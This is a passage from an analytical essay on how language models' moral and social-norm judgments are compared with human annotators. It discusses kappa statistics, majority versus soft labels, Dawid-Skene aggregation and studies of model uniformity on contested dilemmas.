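These are back-calculations from rounded figures, not numbers that Machidon and colleagues report, but rounding can't explain so large a difference. The human figure is a Fleiss kappa, which handles several raters and pools their verdicts to estimate chance agreement. The model figure is a Cohen kappa, which compares two raters and uses each one's own verdict frequencies. The choice of kappa can't explain the difference either, because two raters who agree on 89 per cent of two-verdict items must use the verdicts at similar rates, and their chance agreement can't be much below 0.5. Chance agreement of 0.22 requires more than two verdicts. Most likely the model's kappa pools all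 five parts of the test, which have different answer options, such as "morally wrong" in one part and "option A better" in another.

The two kappas therefore can't be compared. If the model's 88.9 per cent had the same chance level as the human figure, its kappa would be about 0.77, barely above the annotators' 0.755. Agreement among the leading models is a better comparison, because it is also a Fleiss kappa and its implied chance level is 0.52. These models agreed on 91.2 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.815, so they seem to agree with each other more than the annotators do.

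### Which human baseline?

The raw figures, 88.1 and 88.9 per cent, aren't a fair comparison either, because the annotators' figure is how often one person matches another, while the model's is how often it matches a majority. A fair comparison would need to use how often an annotator matches the majority.

With three annotators and two verdicts, every item is either unanimous or split two to one. All three pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous item, and one pair in three agrees on a split item. If $u$ is the share of unanimous items, then

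$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.881,$$

which makes $u$ about 0.82. Every annotator matches the majority on the unanimous items and two in three match it on the rest, so the average annotator matches it on

$$0.82 + 0.18 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.94$$

of the items. The same people with the same votes have a baseline of either 88 or 94 per cent, and the best model is above one and below the other. A writer who wants the model to win can pick the lower baseline, and one who wants people to win can pick the higher.

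The annotators' 94 per cent score is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority they are scored against. Leaving out that vote would fix this, but with three annotators only two votes would remain, and those can tie.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results. They think a majority label is a poor standard when there is no objective right answer, or when missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. A moral realist might deny that moral questions lack objective answers but could easily accept that missing obvious cases is worse, since calling torture fine is a worse mistake than misjudging a white lie.

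Scored this way, the annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study get 88.1 per cent. The best model would get between 83 and 89 per cent, assuming it matches the majority on at least half of the split items. The exact figure depends on how its errors divide between split and unanimous items, so these summary figures don't show whether the model agrees with individual annotators more than they agree with each other.

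This fairer scoring still favours a good predictor. On the 70–30 item, a random person matches another 58 per cent of the time, while someone who always says "wrong" matches 70 per cent of the time. Resnick and colleagues also propose a measure called *rater equivalence*, the smallest panel of people whose combined judgment scores as well as the classifier. On this item, a three-person majority matches a random individual 61.4 per cent of the time and a five-person majority 63.5 per cent. A panel's majority vote never does better than 70 per cent, however large the panel.

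Comparisons restricted to contested items need even more care. When three annotators split two to one, a random pair of them agrees only a third of the time, while a coin toss matches any given annotator half the time, so the coin seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (2024) makes a similar point about two people who disagree: a third label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, and it might match one of them. A random labeller can therefore look better when a dataset contains more uncertain items.

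Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared humans and models on more equal terms, though with political texts rather than moral scenarios. Three PhD students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 models applied the same written instructions to texts from 14 studies. The students, who are also the paper's authors, did not discuss difficult cases, because the models would not have had that benefit. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students. A model that disagrees with the majority label on such a text may therefore be no more mistaken than the student who was outvoted.

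The crowdworkers agreed with the students much less than the models did. So "human performance" also depends on which humans a researcher hires, and most moral datasets rely on crowdworkers.

### Do models predict norms better than people do?

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, compared models with individual people directly. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average US rating for each scenario, and measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the actual averages.

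GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants was. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 99.5 per cent of them, GPT-5 better than 99.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 98.0. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but every model still beat at least 96 per cent of them when its estimates were rounded in the same way.

Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, found this all the more impressive because what people typically say defines the right answer, so the game was "rigged in favor of humans". But the scoring put individual participants at a disadvantage. They were asked for their own ratings, not to guess the average, so an unusual opinion counted as an error even if the person knew it was unusual.

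The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For the median scenario, the average rating had a standard error of 0.32, based on about 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about $0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2$ points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, individual ratings differ from the mean by about 1.6 points on average, around twice the models' error. Participants who reported their own views would have this larger error even if they knew every scenario's mean exactly.

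Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is more than their own preference, so the participants were in effect estimating the norm too. That is reasonable for behavior like belching in church, but ratings also reflect personal taste and how each person uses a ten-point scale. Strimling and colleagues list the mismatch between the tasks as a limitation and suggest giving people the same prediction task.

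Estimates this close still require a great deal of knowledge about American manners. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. It also made some odd mistakes. For example, it rated reading in church at 2.73, while participants, perhaps thinking of hymnals and scripture, rated it at 6.43.

The advantage shrinks outside the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated. They scored each respondent against the average of the other respondents, so that nobody gained slightly from having their own rating in the average. Averaged over the societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than 82 per cent of respondents, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58 per cent, GPT-5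 than 55 per cent and GPT-5.4 than 46 per cent. In individual societies, the share of respondents a model outperformed ranged from 2 to 99 per cent. The respondents were again giving their own opinions rather than predicting other people's, so a model that does worse than half of them is not predicting the local norm very well. But the scenarios and the rating scale differed from those in the American study, so culture may not explain the whole drop.

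In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), people and models did the same prediction task, though it concerned toxic comments rather than norms or morals. At least 50 members of a group, such as women, said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Other people and several models estimated what percentage of the group found it toxic. A single GPT estimate was closer to the actual percentage than a single person's for every gender group tested. People tended to guess too low, and their guesses varied much more than the models' did. At least for this kind of judgment, models can predict a group's answers better than individuals can, even when both do the same task.

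Amin and colleagues also found that one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own verdicts. This is a lower bar than it may seem, because an average of so few verdicts is imprecise. If a comment divides people 70 to 30, the average of five verdicts has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 / 5 = 0.042$, the same as an estimate that is off by about 20 percentage points.

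Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model shifts from estimating how many people would object to a comment to judging whether it fits a definition of toxicity. If the same happens with moral items, more reasoning about whether an act is wrong could lower a model's agreement score.

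## What can be done with disagreement besides taking the majority?

Researchers can do more with annotators' votes than store the majority verdict. Which alternative makes sense depends on why the annotators disagreed, and a three-to-two tally doesn't show why.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. An annotator who has stopped reading may click "not wrong" under a story about kicking a dog. That vote carries no information about anyone's morals, so the researcher should remove it or give it less weight. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring how far annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other, which a researcher can do by asking the same person the same question twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators in four language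 tasks gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time. If a question has two possible answers and slips are random, two people with identical views who are this inconsistent will also disagree with each other about a quarter of the time.

Other splits come from facts missing from the scenario. For the item "I read my daughter's messages without telling her," one annotator may picture a nine-year-old who has been getting messages from a stranger, while another pictures a twenty-year-old student. They give opposite verdicts, although they might agree about either case. Researchers can add the daughter's age and the parent's reason for reading the messages, or let annotators answer that they can't tell. The Reddit forum behind SCRUPLES has a verdict for this, which *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes as meant for posts that never clarify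 the details the judgment depends on. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) introduced a system that asks for such details. It shows the user Delphi's initial verdict together with a question, and its training rewarded questions whose answers could change the verdict.

Some disagreement also comes from real moral differences. Suppose annotators are judging this case: "My mother has dementia and keeps asking where my father is. He died in March. I tell her he's at the shops." They could learn everything about this family and still disagree, because some think the mother is owed the truth and others think it cruel to make her hear of his death every afternoon. Neither group has made a mistake, and rewording the case won't make them agree. A researcher who wants to describe what people think has to keep both verdicts.

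It is often hard to tell from the votes alone why annotators disagreed. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive tweets by hand into causes such as sloppiness, missing context and subjectivity. Xu and Jurgens report that subjectivity was the most common cause.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about benefit to the person described, with a kappa of 0.92. Kappa was only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable, even though the annotators had the consequences in front of them. Careless annotators would not have reached 0.92 on the question about benefit, and the stated consequences left less room for guessing at facts, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably moral. Some philosophers hope that moral disputes mostly rest on ignorance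 of non-moral facts, an explanation that *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) criticises. The dilemma results give that explanation little support, though they don't refute it, since the annotators may have filled in different background facts.

### Looking for one hidden truth

Hendrycks and colleagues discarded items on which annotators disagreed when they built ETHICS. This treats disagreement as a defect in the item, which is reasonable for the daughter's messages but not for the mother with dementia, and a filter on agreement removes both.

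Another family of methods keeps the item and works out whom to believe. It goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patient records. They wanted to estimate how often each observer got things wrong when nobody had the true answers to check against. Their method assumes that every item has one true verdict, which nobody sees, and that every annotator reports it with some personal pattern of errors. It starts from a provisional truth, such as the majority verdict on each item, and counts how often each annotator departs from it. It then recalculates the truth, giving more weight to annotators who rarely departed, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The probability that item $i$ has true verdict $k$ is

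$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true verdict is $k$, $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote, and $\theta_j(k, y)$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$.

This works well against careless clicking, but it can go badly wrong with annotators who consistently hold a minority view. Suppose ten annotators judge 100 items and all agree on 60 of them, calling 30 acts wrong and 30 not wrong. The other 40 items are about well-meant lies, which seven annotators always accept and three always condemn. The method takes "not wrong" as the true verdict for all 40, because that makes seven annotators perfect and only three unreliable. That brings the number of items whose supposed true verdict is "not wrong" to 70, and the three strict annotators called 40 of them wrong, an error rate of 57 per cent.

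Now a new item arrives with three votes. Two of the strict annotators say "wrong" and one of the other seven says "not wrong". A simple majority would label it "wrong". Allow everyone a 1 per cent chance of error wherever they have made none so far, and the formula gives

$$\text{wrong: } 0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.003, \qquad \text{not wrong: } 0.7 \times 0.99 \times 0.57^2 \approx 0.225.$$

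The method gives a probability of about 99 per cent that the act is not wrong, so one annotator's vote outweighs the votes of the two strict annotators. The strict annotators were applying a principle without exception, not clicking carelessly, but the method treats their votes as errors because it allows only one true answer per item.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated the problem on a larger scale. They divided 150 artificial annotators into a majority of 80 per cent and a minority of 20 per cent, made the two groups disagree on a varying share of 500 items, and mixed in random answers. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related ones all recovered the majority's views well, but they got the minority's views increasingly wrong as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG, their alternative, infers a separate truth for each group. Its estimates of annotators'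 reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, against 0.58 for the most similar older method. But researchers have to specify who belongs to which group, and the method assumes that all attentive members of a group agree. In the example of the well-meant lies, it would help only if someone had already put the three strict annotators in a group of their own. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could form such groups from the annotators' voting behaviour.

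The same thing seems to happen with real votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two datasets in which dozens of people had rated each piece of content as safe or unsafe. The method assigned a probability of more than 99 per cent to one label being the true one for 92 per cent of items in one dataset and 98 per cent in the other. It also estimated that annotators recognised truly safe content only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Kohli thinks the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but grants that raw vote shares aren't objectively correct either.

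The method infers the hidden truth from patterns of agreement, so it would rate a large group with a shared mistake as highly reliable. A moral realist may like the idea of a hidden truth, since on that view there is a fact about whether the lie to the mother is wrong, but the method has no access to that fact.

### Where models rank when the truth is hidden

This matters for a widely reported comparison of models and people, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). The paper applied a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's method to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, covering over 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. The annotators judged whether a text expressed each of five kinds of moral value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, "Respect your elders and follow traditional values" expresses authority. Skorski and Landowska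 added one language model at a time as an extra annotator, used the method to estimate everyone's error rates, and ranked the model among the people.

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter. They missed a value in 19.4 per cent of the cases where the method inferred that one was present, compared with 52.7 per cent for people. They also raised more false alarms, at 16.1 per cent compared with 10.1 per cent for people. However, DeepSeek and Llama ranked at the 43rd percentile on fairness in Reddit comments, and GPT-5 mini ranked slightly below the middle on three of the five values in news. The Reddit corpus had only six human annotators, so a percentile there is a rank among seven.

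The results on news are the least secure. That corpus has about 73,000 human annotations for 55,000 texts, or 1.3 per text. The language model also labels every text, so it supplies around 43 per cent of the labels from which the method infers the truth. The model is almost bound to agree with the inferred truth, because its own labels did so much to determine it. This is less of a worry for the other two corpora, which have between three and four human annotations per text.

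Even at face value, the study tests recognition of values in text, not judgments about acts. Someone who thinks obedience to elders is nonsense can still see that a tweet appeals to it, and a model that spots every such appeal might give terrible advice about whether to obey. The result is evidence of one part of moral competence, the ability to notice moral considerations when a writer expresses them.

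### Keeping the whole distribution

A *soft label* is the full distribution of annotators' verdicts on an item. For an item on which three of five people said "wrong", the soft label is 60 per cent "wrong" and 40 per cent "not wrong". The researcher then asks the model for a distribution too, and measures how far apart the two are. One simple measure is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|,$$

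where $p(v)$ is the share of people who gave verdict $v$ and $q(v)$ is the model's prediction of that share. With two verdicts, it is just the gap between the predicted and actual share who said "wrong". Another is cross-entropy,

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_v p(v) \ln q(v),$$

which is lowest when the model predicts the human shares exactly. Here are three predictions for an item that divides annotators 60 to 40:

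| Predicted "wrong" / "not wrong" | Matches majority label? | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | Yes | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| 62 / 38 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 45 / 55 | No | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The agreement score gives full marks to the first two predictions and none to the third. But the first prediction, 99 to 1, is by far the furthest from what people said, and the third is fairly close even though it gets the majority wrong. Cross-entropy also penalizes extreme confidence more heavily than total variation distance does. If the first model predicted 99.99 to 0.01 instead, its total variation distance would rise only from 0.39 to 0.40, while its cross-entropy would double to about 3.7. Cross-entropy is therefore the better choice for someone who particularly wants to discourage models from giving a minority view almost no probability.

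Soft labels treat every vote as a real moral judgment. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, an act that everybody condemns gets a soft label of about 95 to 5, and a model trained on that label learns that some people defend the act when nobody does. Disagreement over the daughter's messages also gets counted as moral disagreement. It makes sense to remove careless votes and repair vague items before computing soft labels.

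Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, also need more annotators than the three to five per item that most language datasets have. When five people judge an item on which the population divides 60 to 40, their shares differ from the population's by 17 percentage points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by that much. Kohli studied how many annotators per item a model needs to learn from soft labels, using a task in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. About ten annotators per item gave most of the improvement in matching the distributions, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50.

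With all 100, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement rose to 0.64, from 0.49 when it trained on majority labels. Its accuracy on the majority label was 77.8 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent when it trained on majority labels. At least on that task, a model could learn about the minority without getting worse at predicting the majority.

### Models on contested dilemmas

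Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used human distributions to test models on moral dilemmas. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 from the same Reddit forum and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's style and jargon. To reduce the chance that models would rely on memorised material from the forum, they kept only the 7.2 per cent of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from it. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment was either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and came with a reason. They dropped verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, or that asked for more information.

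Each of ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The share of model verdicts that were "acceptable" was compared with the share of human verdicts that were, and the difference between the two is again the total variation distance. The average difference was about 0.25 for GPT models and about 0.28 for Claude models. A mixed panel of all the models did best, at 0.22. The models' verdicts were close to people's where at least 90 per cent of commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel, because a model often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

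Part of that difference is sampling noise. Two sets of 32 verdicts drawn from the same 50–50 population would differ by 0.10 on average. Another part may come from the retellings, since the commenters judged the original posts and the models judged shorter versions that may have lost details people reacted to. These probably don't account for all of the 0.34 difference, but they make its exact size uncertain.

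Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave, using a language-model classifier to extract the values mentioned in each rationale. They grouped nearly 3,800 expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models drew on considerations that people also raise, but on far fewer of them. Some narrowing is to be expected when 32 answers from one system are compared with single answers from 32 people.

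Russo and colleagues tried to widen the range of verdicts by sampling values that people tend to mention on a given topic and putting them in the prompt. The average difference between model and human shares fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on low-consensus dilemmas from 31 to 5. The 5-point figure needs checking unless those dilemmas had many more judgments than average, because even 32 random draws from the exact human shares would miss by about 7 points on an evenly divided dilemma. The overall improvement is large enough to suggest that models can produce a wider range of verdicts than they do by default.

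The models in that study are from 2024 or early 2025, but later work finds the same uniformity. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models some 2,260 situations in which a user wants advice, such as whether to speak up or keep calm. They compared the models' recommendations with those of ten people per situation. Where people split about evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with each other more than 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 59 per cent for 20 coin tosses. Switching to another company's model would not give a user much more variety, because single answers from ten different models agreed more than 83 per cent of the time. The prompts told models to commit to one option, so the results show what models recommend when a user insists on an answer, not how often they would volunteer that people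 disagree.

It isn't obvious that models' answers should be more varied. Few people would want an adviser who chose answers at random in proportion to public opinion, and Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic rather than a target. They are concerned about scale, because one friend who always favours speaking up has little effect, but a model that gives millions of people the same answer to a disputed question pushes them all in the same direction.

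### Can models tell which items are contested?

A model might always give the same recommendation and still be able to identify questions that divide people. Repeated sampling can't show whether it has this ability, so a separate test is needed. In early tests based on models' uncertainty, models from 2020 scored only 56 to 69 per cent on the contested forum posts that Hendrycks and colleagues had set aside.

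A model's uncertainty may now be an even worse guide to human disagreement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama 2 often gave an action in a moral scenario a middling probability, while GPT-5.1 and other recent large models mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1. It suggests that the likely cause is training that penalises non-committal answers. If a model is sure of nearly every verdict, its uncertainty can't be used to identify contested items. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a similar problem with image classifiers. The uncertainty of eight classifiers correlated only weakly with human disagreement about the images, at 0.24 to 0.55, and measuring disagreement among the classifiers improved the correlation only modestly.

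Asking a model directly what share of people would give each answer works better than sampling its answers repeatedly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Asking for the share tracked human disagreement better in 95 per cent of their comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse on contested items, beating the corresponding ordinary chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. On a random sample of items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62 per cent of comparisons, so the harm was concentrated where people disagreed. Reasoning itself did not cause this, because asking the ordinary chat models to think step by step usually helped them. Amin and colleagues similarly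 found that a reasoning mode could worsen estimates of a group's reactions to toxic comments.

Training a model to flag disagreement can work well. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether four annotators would disagree about which values lay behind arguments on controversial topics. A small Llama model trained for this reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. None of these later studies repeats the test on contested moral verdicts from ETHICS, so they show only that language models can predict disagreement when asked or trained to do so.

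### Modelling individual annotators and choosing juries

A soft label can show that 40 per cent of annotators dissented, but not who they were or whether the same people dissent every time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposed treating each annotator's labels as a separate task. A shared network processes the item, and then a small component for each person predicts that person's vote. The components for the three annotators who condemn well-meant lies would predict "wrong" on lies, without implying that those annotators are unreliable. The method assumes that people have stable habits of judgment and that the dataset contains enough of each person's votes to learn them. It can't learn the habits of an annotator who labelled only eight items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the data needed per person by clustering annotators who tend to agree and modelling the clusters.

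Predicting the distribution of annotators' votes and predicting each annotator's vote are different skills, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, tested them separately. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that, for questions with two answers, entrants had to minimise the distance to the soft label (the distribution of votes) in one task and the error rate on named annotators' votes in the other. A model could be perfect at the first task and weak at the second. For example, if every item divides people 60 to 40, a model that predicts this split but not who is on which side can match an individual's vote only 60 per cent of the time.

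Errors in predicting individual annotators also add up. Homayounirad and colleagues predicted each of four annotators' labels and checked whether the predictions differed, but this detected disagreement with an F1 of only 0.25 to 0.36, worse than guessing. If all four annotators agree on an item and each prediction is independently right 90 per cent of the time, all four predictions will match only about 66 per cent of the time. The method will therefore wrongly flag about a third of such items as disputed. The model trained to detect disagreement directly also had extra training examples, which may account for some of its lead.

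Once a model can predict how individuals vote, a researcher can choose whose predicted votes to count. Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) that Xu and Jurgens describe, works this way. The user specifies the jury's makeup, for instance by age or gender, and the system predicts how such jurors would vote. Suppose 80 per cent of people who have cared for a relative with dementia accept the lie about the father, and 40 per cent of everyone else does. A jury of twelve with two carers would have an expected 5.6 votes for accepting it, just short of half. With eight carers, the expected number is 8, a clear majority. The person who sets up the jury chooses how many carers to include, and the votes can't determine which number is right.

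## Do the labels record convention or the annotators' own opinions?

Soft labels and juries preserve more of the annotators' votes than a majority label does, but researchers have asked annotators quite different questions. Given the item "I went to the supermarket in my pyjamas," an annotator could consistently say that this isn't normal (convention), that most people would disapprove of it (other people's opinions), and that there is nothing wrong with it (the annotator's own opinion). Moral datasets contain answers of all three kinds, but the stored label is often just "wrong" or "bad".

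### The questions behind the labels

The utilitarianism and justice parts of ETHICS asked annotators about other people's opinions. For utilitarianism, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank experiences as a typical person from the US would, so a worker who hates parties should still rank a birthday party above an evening of filing. For justice, they counted a justification for treating someone differently as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary, reasonable person giving it, which annotators could do without accepting it themselves.

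The commonsense part is harder to classify. Workers had to describe a narrator doing something clearly wrong, which sounds like a request for their own verdict. But Hendrycks and colleagues define commonsense morality as the standards that most people intuitively accept, so a worker's verdict must also represent those shared standards. They prompted GPT-3 in both ways too. On justice and deontology they asked whether "most people" would believe a statement reasonable, while on short commonsense items they had the model complete a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". GPT-3's average score on ETHICS combines its answers to both kinds of question.

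Social Chemistry, the source of most of Delphi's training examples, is even further from a simple poll. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers one-line situations, such as headlines from an advice column, and had them write rules of thumb that would explain good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. One such rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." A worker then split each rule into an action and a judgment, and matched the judgment to one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The middle label was "expected/OK", defined in the instructions as "normal; generally expected by society".

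Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the judgment in the rule and not to give their own. Given the rule "It's wrong to live together before marriage", a worker who sees nothing wrong with living together must still mark it as "bad". No question asks whether the worker agrees, so the worker can object only through a separate estimate of what portion of people probably would. The label records what the writer of the rule thought, or thought a child should learn, and the estimate records the worker's guess about the public.

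This design let Forbes and colleagues keep controversial opinions in the data and flag them as such. But Jiang and colleagues list only the judgment, not the estimate of agreement, when they describe what they took from Social Chemistry to train Delphi. Delphi may therefore have learned some unpopular rules with no indication that they were unpopular. Jiang and colleagues also trained it to predict whether "general society" agrees with a statement. The statements were workers' rules and automatic reversals of them, so the labels did not come from polling the public.

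| What people had to answer | Where | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| How would a typical person from the US rank these experiences? | ETHICS, utilitarianism | Other people's opinions |
| Could an ordinary, reasonable person give this ground? | ETHICS, justice | Other people's opinions |
| Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | ETHICS, short commonsense items | Own verdict, or a guess at the common one |
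| Was the person who posted this in the wrong? | Reddit forum | Own verdict |
| Which label matches the rule's judgment? | Social Chemistry | The rule writer's view |
| What portion of people probably agree? | Social Chemistry | Other people's opinions |
| How much cultural pressure do you, or people you know, feel about this? | Social Chemistry | Convention |

The answers in Social Chemistry show that annotators' own moral judgments can differ from the conventions they report. Forbes and colleagues plotted moral judgment against cultural pressure and found that the two mostly rise together. But workers marked some actions as good or bad while reporting that their culture leaves them to the individual, and reported strong pressure about others that they marked as morally neutral.

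### Are moral rules different from conventional ones?

Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed etiquette and ethics in the Norm Bank. They cite work in moral psychology according to which there is "no conceptually coherent distinction" between moral norms and social conventions, and conclude that a dataset should include both.

That work responds to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who has argued since the 1970s that even small children draw the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his test. The experimenter tells a child about someone who pushes another child off a swing, and asks whether this is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher had no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at a school in another country, and why. Turiel classifies the judgment as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong whatever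 the authorities say and wherever it happens, and as conventional if the child thinks it is wrong only where there is a rule against it. By age four, most children made moral judgments about hitting and conventional ones about wearing pyjamas to school. They usually explained the moral judgments by the harm to the victim, and the conventional ones by rules, expectations or the risk of punishment.

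As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Turiel's test distinguishes moral judgments from non-moral ones. It does not show which judgments are true, so a judgment it classifies as moral can still be mistaken.

Critics have challenged the link between morality and harm. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Americans in Chicago. The Hindus thought it a serious moral offence for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, although this seems to hurt nobody. Turiel replied that the Hindus believed it did hurt somebody, because the father's soul would not receive salvation. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then asked people about shocking acts without an obvious victim, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked directly whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife,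 a poorer city in Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, though social class made a larger difference than city.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, which Jiang and colleagues cite, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) challenged the claim that people condemn harmful acts whether or not an authority permits them. They suspected that earlier experiments had supported the claim because they used only playground offences, so they gave 1,635 unpaid, anonymous internet volunteers examples from adult life as well. Of those who judged the spanking case, 44 per cent said that a teacher could spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the head teacher allowed it, and 5 per cent said so when both forbade it. For physical abuse in commando training, the figures were 58 and 9 per cent.

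These differences are large, but when a teacher spanks a pupil against orders, people may object to either the spanking or the disobedience. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking could condemn her for the disobedience alone, without treating a moral rule as a matter of authority. For other acts, most people's verdicts did not depend on authority. Only 15 per cent accepted the abuse of prisoners even when the authorities allowed it, and only 14 per cent accepted hair-pulling. Other researchers have disputed the methods of Kelly and colleagues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments.

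The psychology that Jiang and colleagues cite supports putting rules about pyjamas and rules about hitting in one dataset, which would be reasonable if Turiel's critics are completely right that no sharp line separates them. Even then, it wouldn't justify mixing answers to "is this normal here?" with answers to "do you think this is wrong?", because a person can answer those two questions differently about the same act, whatever kind of rule the act breaks.

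### A dataset of expectations only

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) set out in *NORMBANK* to collect social expectations without moral verdicts. They told annotators to describe observable social life. Each annotator got a setting and a behaviour, such as drinking coffee in a café, and described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee is expected of a customer, for instance, but not of a barista on duty. *NORMBANK* contains 155,000 norms.

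The three labels still combine duty with likelihood. "Expected" covers what duty requires and what people are very likely to do, while "unexpected" covers both the forbidden and the merely improbable. Driving slightly over the speed limit is forbidden and very common, so it fits both labels. Giving a kidney to a stranger and spitting on a dentist's floor are both "unexpected". A model that predicts these labels perfectly may still be unable to distinguish what people object to from what they seldom do.

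An annotator can also be wrong about a convention. When Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check the norms, one wrongly marked it as unexpected for Cambodians to honour their ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, apparently because they didn't know the tradition. Even so, the same person could have accurately reported their own opinion of the practice. A split vote about convention can therefore come from ignorance of the custom, whereas annotators can differ in their personal opinions without anyone being mistaken.

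### Experiments on wording

The question researchers ask would matter less if annotators answered the same way regardless of its wording. Two experiments provide evidence on whether they do, though neither used moral scenarios.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked one group "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the other two whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave one of them detailed guidelines on the criteria and the other only a short definition. Pairs of annotators agreed on 73.9 per cent of posts in the personal group (kappa 0.20), 93.7 per cent in the group with guidelines (0.78) and 72.5 per cent in the group with the short definition (0.15).

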